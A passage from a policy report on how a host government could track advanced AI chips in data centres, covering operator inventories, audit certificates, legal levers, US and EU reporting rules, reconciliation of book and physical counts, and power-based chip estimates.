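Cloud providers normally can't inspect their customers' code or data, because they design their systems to keep it private, but they can still make a good guess at the type of work. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that a very large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and that the chips exchange data in regular patterns with little traffic to the internet. Software trained on such data has distinguished between AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran those workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial data centre's, and even a 5% error rate would mean 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. A customer could also disguise a training run, though this would slow it down.

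Even a correct classification would not show what the customer wanted the model for. A bank and an army could train similar models, and the power and network data would look much the same.

When a cloud operator rents chips to a reseller, the operator's records may not identify the end user. For example, Microsoft has agreed to rent capacity from Nebius, so Nebius's bills would name Microsoft, and the names of any Microsoft customers on those machines would be in Microsoft's books. If the reseller is a small company in another country, the host state may have no way to see its books. The first operator can honestly report only that a reseller rented the chips, and the registry should have a separate category for such rentals so that nobody mistakes the reseller for the user.

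A customer can also split its work among several operators to stay below a reporting threshold. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud. A national registry could detect some of this splitting within its own country by adding up what each operator reports about a customer and its parent company.

### Access logs

Access logs show who entered a room or used a system, and when. They don't directly provide any of the information the registry needs, but they are useful after a server has gone missing, when an investigator needs to know who could have taken it or changed its record.

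Microsoft keeps detailed records of who enters and leaves its server rooms. People entering the building identify themselves with two factors, including biometrics, and pass through a metal detector when they enter and leave the server floor. The data centre's managers approve each access request for a limited time and review the whole access list every quarter. The system automatically logs every entry and exit, and cameras cover the loading areas and the front and back of every rack. AWS requires people to badge in and out of its server rooms.

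A door log shows that a technician was in the hall for 40 minutes, but not what the technician carried out. An investigator would need the video for that, and Microsoft keeps video for at least 90 days, which may be too short for a registry with quarterly returns. If a server left on 2 January, the first list without it would be dated 31 March. Microsoft could delete the recording on 2 April, probably before anyone at the ministry had read the list. Local law overrides Microsoft's 90-day minimum, so a host state could require video from loading docks to be kept for a year.

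Operators also log the use of their administrative systems, presumably including the inventory database. Oracle limits who can see its security logs, encrypts them where possible and guards against systems overwriting them. It also moves the logs of internet-facing systems to machines that are not on the internet. AWS logs any use of the roles its support staff use to help customers. Records like these can show which employee changed a server's status from "installed" to "scrapped".

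All these measures protect the company from thieves and dishonest employees. They would not stop a company from shipping its own chips abroad from its own loading dock with a valid ticket. In a colocation data centre, though, the landlord runs the doors and the dock, so the logs do not belong to the tenant whose chips are in question.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates cover

Operators may answer questions about their records by producing a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's examination of a company's controls over security and related matters. The SOC 2 criteria mention an inventory of information assets as one thing an auditor may consider when judging how well a company controls access. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, includes a control under which a company maintains an inventory of its information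 and associated assets, with their owners.

An auditor might pick a few dozen new servers and check that each has a ticket and an entry in the inventory. This is useful evidence that the company follows its procedures, particularly in a "Type 2" report, which covers months rather than a single day. But neither certificate requires anyone to count all the AI chips or state a total, so a company could hold both even if its inventory was wrong by hundreds of chips.

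AWS says independent auditors check it against more than 2,600 requirements. They may interview staff about the disposal of storage media, watch camera footage, observe entrances and examine equipment such as door access devices. AWS does not list counting servers among its examples of what auditors do.

A certificate may also cover less than it seems to. Oracle's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3)* (2024), the public summary of this kind of audit, lists the cloud services it covers by name, such as Block Volume and MySQL HeatWave. That list is little help to a registry of buildings and chips. According to Oracle's *Physical and Environmental Security*, Oracle also puts some of its cloud hardware in other companies' data centres and evaluates those companies partly by their own SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attestations. An official who relied on Oracle's certificate could therefore be relying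 on those companies' attestations too. Before giving a certificate any weight, the official should find out which buildings and dates it covers and whether the auditor tested the hardware inventory.

### When Microsoft's records failed

Microsoft's best-documented failures involved security logs and keys. No comparable failure of its hardware inventory is public, but an inventory could fail in the same ways.

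In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of its security log data for more than two weeks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A bug in the company's own monitoring software caused the loss. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and restarted the software periodically until it had a proper fix, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. The cloud services kept running, so customers had no obvious sign of the fault. Microsoft told the affected customers and said the fault was unrelated to a security breach.

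Telemetry could fail in the same way. A ministry that later found a two-week gap in an operator's data would not know whether a bug or a person had caused it. Ministries should require operators to report gaps as soon as they find them. Operators should also keep door logs on a different system from machine logs, so that one fault can't erase both.

In the other, more serious case, hackers whom the US government linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, in May and June 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that they had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the tokens that identify users. Microsoft's systems therefore treated them as valid users. An access log that depended on such tokens could be complete and unaltered and still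 name the wrong person.

The US State Department was able to discover the intrusion before Microsoft did because it had paid for a premium service that included a log of mailbox access. Customers on cheaper plans had no such log. Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021 but delayed doing so.

Microsoft was also slow to correct its own account. In September 2023 it published what it believed was the likely cause of the theft. It admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that this was inaccurate, but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. The Board judged the company's security culture inadequate and recommended that all cloud providers include basic audit logs at no extra charge. A host-state ministry would have much less influence over Microsoft than a US government board, so it should put a deadline for corrections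 in the law rather than rely on repeated requests.

Microsoft has since made improvements in the areas that failed. By its own figures, in November 2025 it was collecting security logs centrally and keeping them for two years. More than 72% of its services used its standard log format, though about a quarter still did not fully comply with it. Microsoft had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign identity tokens for its main business login system to better-protected hardware.

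### Ledgers that expose later changes

An operator can change an old entry in an ordinary database without leaving any sign of it. An append-only ledger makes this much harder, because users can add entries but can't change or delete them. Microsoft keeps the hardware identities from Project Odyssey in this kind of ledger.

In a simple tamper-evident log, software calculates a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each new entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

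A company that controlled the whole ledger could get around this by recalculating every later fingerprint. Microsoft's product counters this with protected areas inside processors and with cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check. A ministry could do so more cheaply by collecting each operator's latest fingerprint every week and keeping it. If the operator later changed any earlier record, its ledger would no longer produce the same fingerprint. The fingerprint contains no readable business information, so operators would have little reason to object.

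In Project Odyssey, the first ledger entry is the supplier's own signed list. The signature shows who made the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is accurate. If a supplier lists 100 servers and ships 90, the ledger will still show 100. It will also omit any server that nobody entered. Staff can correct honest mistakes only by adding a new entry, so the mistakes stay visible, and an inspector should expect plenty of corrections in a ledger that people actually use.

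The main benefit is that an operator has to commit to its records before it knows what an inspector will ask. A company that learned of an investigation could no longer alter its inventory in the weeks before the visit. To deceive the inspector, it would need to have entered false data from the start and kept them consistent with its repair tickets, telemetry and bills.

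## Getting lawful access to the records

Operators have little reason to show a host state any of these records unless a law, licence or contract obliges them to. In late 2026 the Malaysian government told operators across its 117 approved data centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed and the six other companies on the US blacklist, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Most operators probably complied, since none wants to be blacklisted too, but the government could not verify this without their customer lists.

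### Six levers

| Lever | When it is strongest | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Any time after it passes | Slow to pass, and needs penalties that someone will enforce |
| Operating licence | At issue and at each renewal | Some tenants may not need a licence |
| Import permit | While the chips are at the border | Misses chips already in the country |
| Power connection | Before the utility switches the site on | Binds the building's owner, not the tenants |
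| Tax incentive | Each year the company claims it | A company can give up the tax break |
| Contract | Before signing | Binds only the companies that sign |

Only a statute can reach every company, including a tenant that brought its own servers into a finished building years ago. A statute also protects honest operators, because a cloud company that volunteers its customers' names may be in breach of contract, whereas commercial contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires. The statute can be short if the required fields are listed in a regulation, which the ministry can change without going back to parliament. Malaysia's data centre bill is not due to reach the cabinet until 2027, so the ministry would need another way to get the records in the meantime.

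An operating licence could fill that gap if one already exists. Malaysia's communications regulator has licensed cloud services since 2022, and adding a reporting condition to those licences might be quicker than passing a new act. The trade ministry would have to persuade the regulator to add it, and a company that uses chips only for its own work might not be licensed.

Import permits work because delay is expensive. If an H100 rents for US$2 an hour, a shipment of 1,000 chips that sits in a warehouse for a week costs its owner about US$336,000 in lost rent, so most importers would rather fill in a form. But an understaffed ministry could easily cause the same delay by processing forms slowly, and importers would soon complain to the prime minister's office. The safest design is a permit that issues automatically when the importer submits a complete list of serial numbers, which officials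 check afterwards.

The power connection gives the Malaysian government strong leverage for now, because existing data centre capacity is only about a ninth of the power supply it has approved, and most of the approved sites still need to be connected. A condition on the connection would bind the building's owner, who would then have to write the same duty into each tenant's lease. The government loses nearly all of this leverage once a site opens. Cutting off the power would harm every customer in the building, perhaps including a bank or a hospital, and operators know that no minister would do that over missing records.

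Tax incentives are easier to enforce because companies have to apply to the state for them. The state can deny relief for any year in which a company files no inventory, though a smuggler would presumably give up the relief rather than file.

Contracts allow the most detailed requirements. A government that rents cloud computing or leases land to a data centre can specify the record fields, deadlines and inspection rights it wants. The operator will expect something in return, and disputes may go to arbitration abroad.

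### Why timing matters

A state's leverage usually falls once a site is built, because most approvals are one-off. The economist Raymond Vernon described the opposite pattern in mining in 1971. A mining company could dictate terms before it invested, but lost its bargaining power once it had sunk its money into a mine that it couldn't move. His theory only partly fits AI data centres, because the building and the substation can't move, but much of the money goes into machines that can be taken away by lorry.

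However, operators still need things from the government after a site opens, because they replace chips every few years and want to expand. A ministry can therefore keep using import permits and annual tax relief as leverage, but it loses the leverage of planning and power approvals. It should write the reporting duty into the first approval for the whole life of the site, and use a statute to cover existing sites. It should also check whether its investment agreements promise companies that the rules won't change.

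Analysts have warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the growth of Malaysia's data centres, CNA reported, so pushing too hard for records is risky. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also ruled out US conditions that would stop Chinese companies from investing in the country. A registry is compatible with his position because it records who owns and uses the chips without barring anyone.

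### Four forms of access

The law also has to settle how officials will see the records.

| Form | Skill the regulator needs | What the operator can withhold | Security risk at a weak agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic filed reports | One analyst who can handle large tables | Anything it leaves off the list | High: the agency holds a full copy |
| Read-only data feed | Engineers to maintain each connection | Anything it keeps out of the feed | Highest: a stolen password shows current data |
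| Inspection of the live system on site | A database specialist for a few days a year | Records in another database or behind a filter | Low: inspectors take little away |
| Signed records deposited with a third party | A lawyer to draft the release terms | Anything false or missing from the start | Low at the agency, but the third party becomes a target |

Filed reports suit a small agency best. An operator with 70,000 chips would send 70,000 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet, and one analyst could check them for blanks, duplicates and changes since the last quarter. But the operator prepares the report in its own time and can leave out a warehouse. A named director should therefore sign each report and face prosecution for signing one they know is false.

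A data feed is probably a mistake for a weak regulator. Each operator would have its own format, and someone at the ministry would have to notice when a connection broke or a software update changed the meaning of a field. Sensible operators would build a separate copy for the ministry rather than connect it to their working database, and a copy can omit rows just as a report can. The data would be fresher than a quarterly list, but the ministry does not have the staff to read a new list every day.

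To inspect the live system, an official sits beside the operator's staff while they search the inventory the company itself uses. The official should bring serial numbers from the last filed report and decide on the day which ones to look up. It also helps to ask for something the operator could not have prepared, such as a list of every machine whose status changed in the past 30 days. A hyperscaler may run its inventory from another country, so the law should require the operator to make the records readable at the local site, wherever they are stored.

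With a deposit, the operator signs its complete inventory each quarter, encrypts it and gives it to a custodian such as a bank or a notary. The ministry keeps only a fingerprint of the file, which shows whether anyone has altered it. The law lists the events that let the ministry open the file, such as a missed report or a failed inspection. A dishonest operator could deposit a false list or an empty file, so the ministry should also open a few deposits at random every year. It should expect some operators to fight a release in court and have a good lawyer draft the release terms.

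A small agency could combine three of these and leave the feed for later. Quarterly reports would give each chip's serial number, model, site and owner, and name only the largest customers and their parent companies. Rack positions and the full customer list would go into the deposit. Officials would read the live system at a few sites a year, mainly to check it against the company's filings.

### What the US collects under its November rule

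The US government will soon have much of the information that Malaysia wants. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a US licence to export or re-export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also covers transfers within those countries, so a Malaysian company may need a US licence to sell its chips to another Malaysian company. BIS decides applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

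Chips going to a company headquartered in the US, or with an American ultimate parent, need no such licence if they are reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor makes the report. If a server maker in Texas ships machines to Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary, the server maker reports. If Microsoft later moves the machines from Malaysia to Singapore, Microsoft is the re-exporter and presumably has to report the move.

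BIS's summary of the rule mentions "certain reporting requirements" without listing them. An older BIS programme for data centres required re-exporters to give the recipient's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and export classification of the goods. If the new reports are similar, they will show how many chips Microsoft received in Malaysia, but not their serial numbers or current location.

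The reports presumably go to BIS, which administers the rule. The summary includes no right for host governments to see them. BIS will also have licence applications for shipments to other companies, so it should end up with a record of nearly every advanced American chip that lawfully enters Malaysia from now on, while Malaysia will have only the records it collects itself.

The second part of the rule requires anyone to get a licence before sending chips that they know will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Many of the operators that most interest a Malaysian registry will therefore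 spend those 90 days assembling documents about their customers for BIS.

Those papers may not have existed before the new BIS rule. BIS had treated remote computing as outside its rules since an advisory opinion in January 2009, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud operator therefore had little export-control reason to find out who ultimately owned a company that only logged in from abroad. The new rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check their customers' direct and indirect ownership. A host state that wants the same information can now ask for a copy of an existing file, which takes the operator little work to provide.

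The host state should ask the companies for copies of their US export licence filings. Johari asked the US government, which may refuse or take a long time. US law generally keeps these filings from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. That restriction applies to the US government, so a Malaysian importer can normally hand over its own paperwork. A permit condition could require every importer to send the ministry whatever it or its supplier filed with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), within a week of filing.

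Malaysia can also try to change the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the five governments could propose that exporters send copies of their reports to the country receiving the chips. BIS is threatening countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. The five governments could reasonably argue that BIS should not punish a country for failing to track chips after refusing to tell its government where they went.

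Copies of American filings would still leave a registry incomplete. They would omit chips that arrived before November and stayed with the same owner, and Chinese-made chips that contain no controlled American technology. Smugglers' filings would be false or missing.

### The Data Center Validated End User programme

BIS has already designed a reporting form for foreign data centres. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme through a rule in the Federal Register (2024). A data centre that passed a security review could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS expected about ten applications.

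Applicants had to describe their physical security, staff access, network, suppliers and export compliance, and list their current and potential customers. They also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. After approval, the data centre had to report to BIS twice a year, including as appropriate:

- its current inventory of the chips and other items it had received under the programme
- when each delivery arrived and who received it
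- how it was using its computing power
- its current customers and how much each one used

A report covering January to June was due on 15 July, and one covering July to December was due on 15 January. If a chip disappeared on 2 July, the first inventory without it would not be due for 197 days. These reports are a good starting point for a registry form, but a host state should add serial numbers and shorten the reporting interval.

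Under the rule, the host government did not receive these reports, but it did have a role in the application. US agencies considered whether it had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, and the company had to get its own government to discuss those assurances with Washington. A host state could have asked the company at that point for a copy of every report. It would have had more leverage than most weak regulators ever have, because the company needed its help before any chips arrived.

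The programme's current status is unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised it, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and added two kinds of authorisation, Universal and National VEU. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left it in the regulations. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* warned in February 2026 that a later administration could still revive the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which probably ends the Universal and National versions and may restore the programme of October 2024. BIS's summary does not mention the programme, so an official should confirm its status with BIS before offering any company assurances.

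### Two European schemes

The European Union has tried both mass reporting and close supervision of a few large companies.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, roughly the draw of four Blackwell racks, to report every year on matters such as energy use, water use and waste heat. The figures go into a European database. Operators do not have to list their machines, so the data would not be much use for counting chips, but the scheme shows what happens when governments ask thousands of sites for data.

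The European Commission estimates that only a little over a third of the data centres that should have reported did so in the first round. Some of the shortfall may be because the scheme was new and several member states were late in writing the directive into national law. The response was poor even though operators had been promised that information about individual data centres would stay confidential. The Commission's detailed regulation of 2024 binds both the Commission and the member states to this, and the public sees only totals. Technology companies and their trade associations had lobbied for that protection.

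Confidentiality was therefore not enough to make companies report. A host state with a few dozen operators can keep a list of who owes a return and telephone those that are late, which would be hard to do across Europe. It should also avoid copying the European secrecy clause in full. Rack positions need protection while the machines are there, but a national total by chip model reveals very little, and publishing it lets outsiders notice when it looks wrong.

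The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, takes the second approach. It is meant to stop a failure at a technology supplier from bringing down banks and insurers. Financial companies must keep a register of their technology contracts. When a cloud service supports a critical function, the contract must give the financial company and its regulator rights to enter, inspect and audit the provider, and to copy important documents on site. If an audit would affect the provider's other customers, the two sides can agree on another way to give the same assurance.

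This approach uses contracts on a large scale, because regulators reach the cloud company through customers they already control. A host state without a data centre law could similarly restrict its ministries and banks to cloud operators that accept inspection of their inventories. This restriction would not reach a neocloud whose customers are all abroad.

DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important providers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The supervisors can demand information and inspect premises, and the providers pay for the oversight. A provider that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with US$100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about US$2.7 million a day, or roughly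 US$500 million over six months.

Even before DORA, European banks audited cloud providers jointly so that each bank didn't have to send its own team. Supervisors have been able to use their direct powers under DORA for only about a year, which is too short to tell how a hyperscaler will behave when a supervisor insists on seeing something the company doesn't want to show. Inspections outside the EU need the provider's consent, and the foreign government must not object. A small state would have far less to threaten a hyperscaler with than the EU does, but it would have the advantage of counting chips on its own territory.

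### Answering the operators' objections

Operators will object that their inventories contain trade secrets. A rival that knew how many chips a company had, and which models, could estimate its costs and guess its plans. A commentary from Fudan University similarly describes US reviews of foreign chip buyers as largely one-way transparency that would expose highly sensitive commercial information. The concern is fair, particularly where the ministry that runs the registry also negotiates with the operator's competitors. The state can reduce the danger by not asking for prices, designs or future orders, none of which it needs. The law should also list the purposes for which officials may use the data and make leaking it a crime. Registry staff should not work on investment deals. In return for each filing, the ministry could give the operator a dated receipt to show its bank.

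The registry needs only the names of large customers and their parent companies. It doesn't need the names of individual users, or any code, prompts or files, so the privacy objection is weaker than it would be if officials wanted to see what customers were doing. Operators could tell customers about the disclosure in their contracts. Some customers will go elsewhere, and they may include a few that the ministry most wanted to know about.

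Operators that keep their sites secret, as Amazon does, may resist a national list on security grounds. This objection is weakest for site addresses, which the utility and the planning office already have. Under the American VEU programme, Bureau of Industry and Security regulations even identify each approved data centre by name and location. A list of which racks hold the newest chips, and which chips are still in boxes by the loading dock, is much more dangerous. That information belongs in the deposit, or on the operator's own system for an inspector to read. The News International describes Malaysia's planned registry as public. Publishing national totals would be reasonable, but publishing serial numbers and rack positions would be reckless. A small agency can cheaply protect the data it does hold by keeping the registry on encrypted computers that are never connected to the internet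 and forbidding staff to email it.

Conflicting laws are the hardest problem, because an operator that says it cannot disclose a contract may be right. The customer's home country may forbid disclosure, and a promise of confidentiality from the host state will not change that. The American VEU rule called for customer lists from applicants "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". A host state could adopt a tighter version of that exception, requiring any operator that withholds a customer's name to identify the law that prevents disclosure and still report the customer's home country and the number of chips it rents. The ministry could then count the chips, raise the matter with the other government, and check whether one operator was claiming the exception far more often than the rest.

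## Reconciling the operator's books with outside records

A ministry that has an operator's inventory can first test it against the operator's own count. The operator takes its opening stock, which is what staff found at the previous count, then adds receipts and subtracts removals. The result is the book inventory, or what should be present according to the records. Staff then count the actual chips to get the physical inventory. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the nuclear version of this sum:

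MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, X is the total of increases, and Y is the total of decreases. MUF, or material unaccounted for, is the difference before anyone has explained it. In a chip registry, the operator would then look for known causes, and the remainder would be the unexplained difference.

At uranium plants, the books always differ somewhat from the measured stock because staff have to weigh and sample powders, gases and liquids. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists the expected error when a plant balances its accounts as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store.

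Chips are discrete items, so measurement error cannot explain a gap between the operator's records and a physical count. The U.S. Department of Energy says the difference for discrete items should be zero, and that any other figure indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that should be investigated. Many of these problems will be innocent. A technician may have installed a spare without scanning it, or a delivery may have arrived during the count. Staff can prevent the second problem by stopping all equipment movements in a hall until they have counted it.

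### A worked ledger

This example is invented. An operator whose chips are all Nvidia H100s closes its books after one year.

| Entry | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 36,000 |
| Receipts | + 6,500 |
| Removals | − 2,500 |
| Book inventory | 40,000 |
| First count | 39,550 |
| Difference | 450 |
| Found in spares | 310 |
| Found in repair | 90 |
| Corrected physical inventory | 39,950 |
| Unexplained difference | 50 |

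The first count missed the spares because staff counted the racks and forgot the storeroom. An official can easily visit a storeroom, but the 90 chips in repair may be at a workshop in another country. If so, the operator should have recorded them as removals and, in Malaysia, obtained an export permit. The ministry should ask for the workshop's receipt with serial numbers, because someone could sell a chip and list it as "in repair".

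The 50 missing chips are 0.125% of the book inventory. An enrichment plant can expect a larger discrepancy, but its missing uranium may be only a weighing error, while these chips exist somewhere and cost about US$1.25 million. Where they were last installed can help explain the discrepancy. If 48 of them came from six servers with eight chips each, somebody probably moved or sold whole servers. If they came from 50 different servers, careless repair records are more likely.

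Totals can hide errors that cancel out. If staff could not find 80 listed chips but did find 30 that nobody had listed, the count would still be 50 short. The ministry should therefore compare serial numbers and ask for a list of both the missing and the unlisted chips.

The 50 chips can also disappear from the accounts, because next year's opening stock will be 39,950 and the books could balance without them. The IAEA distinguishes between a correction, which fixes a known mistake and must identify the entry it corrects, and an adjustment, which records a difference that remains. A registry should enter the 50 as an adjustment and keep their serial numbers on a missing list until someone finds them. It should also add up the adjustments over time. Honest mistakes should sometimes produce a surplus. If an operator loses 50 chips every quarter and never finds any, it will have lost 600 after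 three years, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

### Checking the removals

An operator can also make its books balance by falsifying removal records. If it sold 500 chips to a smuggler and recorded them as scrapped, its count would still match its book inventory. The 2,500 removals therefore need a separate check.

Failures would explain only a few of them. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate observed at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a hypothetical operator with 40,000 chips would replace about 180 a year. The data come from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s and two H100s in those periods. With only six replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.97%, or about 65 to 390 chips a year for the hypothetical operator.

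A commercial operator's rate may well be higher. The study's figure leaves out hardware that staff replaced during initial testing, when errors were about ten times as frequent, and the invented operator had just installed 6,500 new chips. The centre's chips were also liquid-cooled and averaged only 41% to 51% utilisation.

Even 390 failures would leave more than 2,100 removals to explain. Most could be ordinary sales of old machines or transfers to another country, but each should have a buyer or a destination, and the ministry should ask for the recipient's receipt. It should also check whether the chips have left. Microsoft sells used parts through an online platform where recycling companies bid for them, but it cannot sell certain parts until their warranty support expires. A retired chip might therefore wait in a storeroom for months, and the registry should count it as present until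 it leaves.

The repair figure also looks high given the replacement rate. If 180 chips fail each year and each repair takes two months, about 30 should be in repair at any time, but the hypothetical operator reported 90. It may have a slow workshop or a bad batch of chips, and the repair receipts should show which.

### What outside records add

Nearly all the evidence so far has come from the operator. The ministry can compare it with records that others hold, although the operator has some influence over most of these too.

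| Record | Who holds it | Can a weak state get it? | Independence from the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer sales | Chip maker, server makers, resellers | Usually needs the buyer's consent | High for direct sales, lower through resellers |
| Exporters' filings | Exporter and US government | Yes, as copies from the importer | Medium: the seller files them |
| Customs entries | The state's customs service | Yes, but they are hard to search | Low: the importer or its agent declares the goods |
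| Electricity use | Utility | Yes | High, though the operator controls the load |
| Grid applications | Utility or energy regulator | Yes | Low: the developer makes the forecast |
| Financial accounts | Company registry, tax office, lenders | Yes, for local companies | Medium: an auditor checks them |
| Satellite images | Space agencies and private companies | Yes, and some are free | Complete |

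Manufacturers' sales records are the best check on receipts because they can include serial numbers. Financial auditors often ask a company's bank to confirm the balance directly, and a ministry could ask chip suppliers to confirm sales in the same way. The operator would sign a consent form, and the supplier would send its list straight to the ministry, which would compare it with the operator's 6,500 receipts. This is harder when chips pass through several companies. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia's few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, mostly sell to a much larger and more scattered group of resellers. A small reseller may have little to lose by sending a false list.

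The regulator can also check an operator's recorded receipts against exporters' filings. An American exporter has to file a shipment's details electronically before it leaves, and the system issues a transaction number as proof of filing. A host state can ask importers for that number and a copy of the filing. Only US agencies can look up the number, but an importer who invented one would be taking a risk. The filings only give total shipments over time, so they cannot show how many chips are at a site today.

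The ministry can get customs entries from another part of its government. Since a form may describe an AI server simply as a computer, an analyst could search for entries with a high value per kilogram instead. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and contains roughly US$200,000 of chips, or over US$1,500 per kilogram, which is far more than an ordinary server. This search would miss servers whose importers understate their value.

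Sales records, export filings and customs entries may all repeat a quantity from the same invoice, so their agreement might only mean that several people copied it correctly. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness because companies can forge papers or hide behind complicated ownership. They suggest tracing a random sample of chips through the whole chain of documents, including the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. A small agency could manage this for 20 or 30 chips a year, and a forger would need false records from several companies to pass the check.

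Grid applications show only what a developer hopes to build, so they are poor evidence that any chips exist. The size of the finished connection is more useful because it limits how many chips the site can run. A site with a 20-megawatt connection could not run 40,000 H100s at normal loads.

The ministry can check the value of the hardware against the operator's financial accounts. The invented operator's 6,500 new chips would have cost about US$160 million, excluding the rest of the servers. If its accounts showed only US$50 million of new equipment, the ministry should ask whether the operator had leased the chips or never received them. Sales of used machines should also appear as income. However, accounts usually arrive months after the year ends, and a multinational may combine its equipment in several countries into one figure.

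Satellite images can reveal an unregistered data centre. The European Union's Sentinel-2 images are free and, at 10 metres per pixel, sharp enough to show a large new building. Satellite images cannot show how many chips are inside, and cloud cover often blocks the view in tropical countries.

Which outside record is most useful depends on how the operator might be lying. An operator that has secretly sold chips will list more than it has, and its electricity use may be too low for the inventory it lists. If it is hiding chips, suppliers' records may show deliveries missing from its books. Because forging an invoice does not change a meter reading, a small ministry could start with both supplier confirmations and electricity bills.

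Some proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments locate chips by combining supply-chain tracking and power monitoring with intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. A host-state ministry is unlikely to be able to do intelligence work, but it can protect whistleblowers cheaply, and an employee who saw servers leave at night may know about removals that none of these records show.

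### From megawatts to a chip count

Electricity use gives a rough estimate of how many chips are running:

Chips = site power × AI share ÷ (overhead × rated power per chip × average load)

Site power is the average draw at the meter. The AI share is the fraction of the computing equipment's power that goes to AI servers. Overhead is the site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, which allows for cooling. The rated power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip.

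Suppose the invented operator's site averages 50 megawatts. With an AI share of 90%, an overhead of 1.3 and an average load of 70%:

50,000 × 0.9 ÷ (1.3 × 1.275 × 0.7) ≈ 38,800 chips

This is close to the 40,000 in the books, but the assumptions matter a great deal.

| Assumption | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI share | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Overhead | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
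| Average load | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Chips | 24,600 | 38,800 | 56,400 |

The low and high estimates assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction, so the real number is probably well inside that range. But even a 10% error is nearly 4,000 chips, almost 80 times the number missing from the ledger. The estimate also depends on the chip model. If a rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws 125 kilowatts, the same 50 megawatts would power only about 28,000 of them.

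The power check is much better at finding large gaps. If the operator listed 40,000 chips but its site drew only 15 megawatts, even the high estimate would be about 17,000 chips. Bloomberg reported a gap of 50,000 chips at Megaspeed. If those were all H100s in normal use, they would draw about 58 megawatts, which a utility could hardly overlook. However, boxed chips use no electricity, so a low reading shows only that the chips are not running at that site.

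A normal electricity bill is weak evidence that the chips are there, because an operator could also fake a high reading by running heaters or old servers. At US$0.10 per kilowatt-hour, wasting 58 megawatts for a year would cost about US$51 million. The 50,000 missing chips would have cost around US$1.25 billion, so a smuggler could easily afford the electricity.

### Responding to a gap

The ministry should set out its response in advance, so that officials don't have to negotiate each step with the operator.

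| Step | Latest day | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 1 | The ministry sends the missing serial numbers and orders the operator to keep its video and logs |
| Deadline | 15 | The operator locates each chip or identifies the entry it needs to correct |
| Recount | 30 | Staff who did not take part in the first count recount the affected halls |
| Inspection | 45 | Outside inspectors visit |
| Penalty | 60 | The ministry fines the operator or restricts its permits |

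The order to keep video has to come first because the operator may be about to delete it.

A small agency cannot take every case through all five steps. It might accept a written explanation for fewer than eight missing chips and require a recount for eight or more, since eight chips could be a whole server. A gap of 160 H100s would justify an immediate inspection, because a company with that many would be just large enough to have to register under the threshold suggested earlier. The invented operator's 50 missing chips would lead to a recount, and to an inspection if they came from whole servers.

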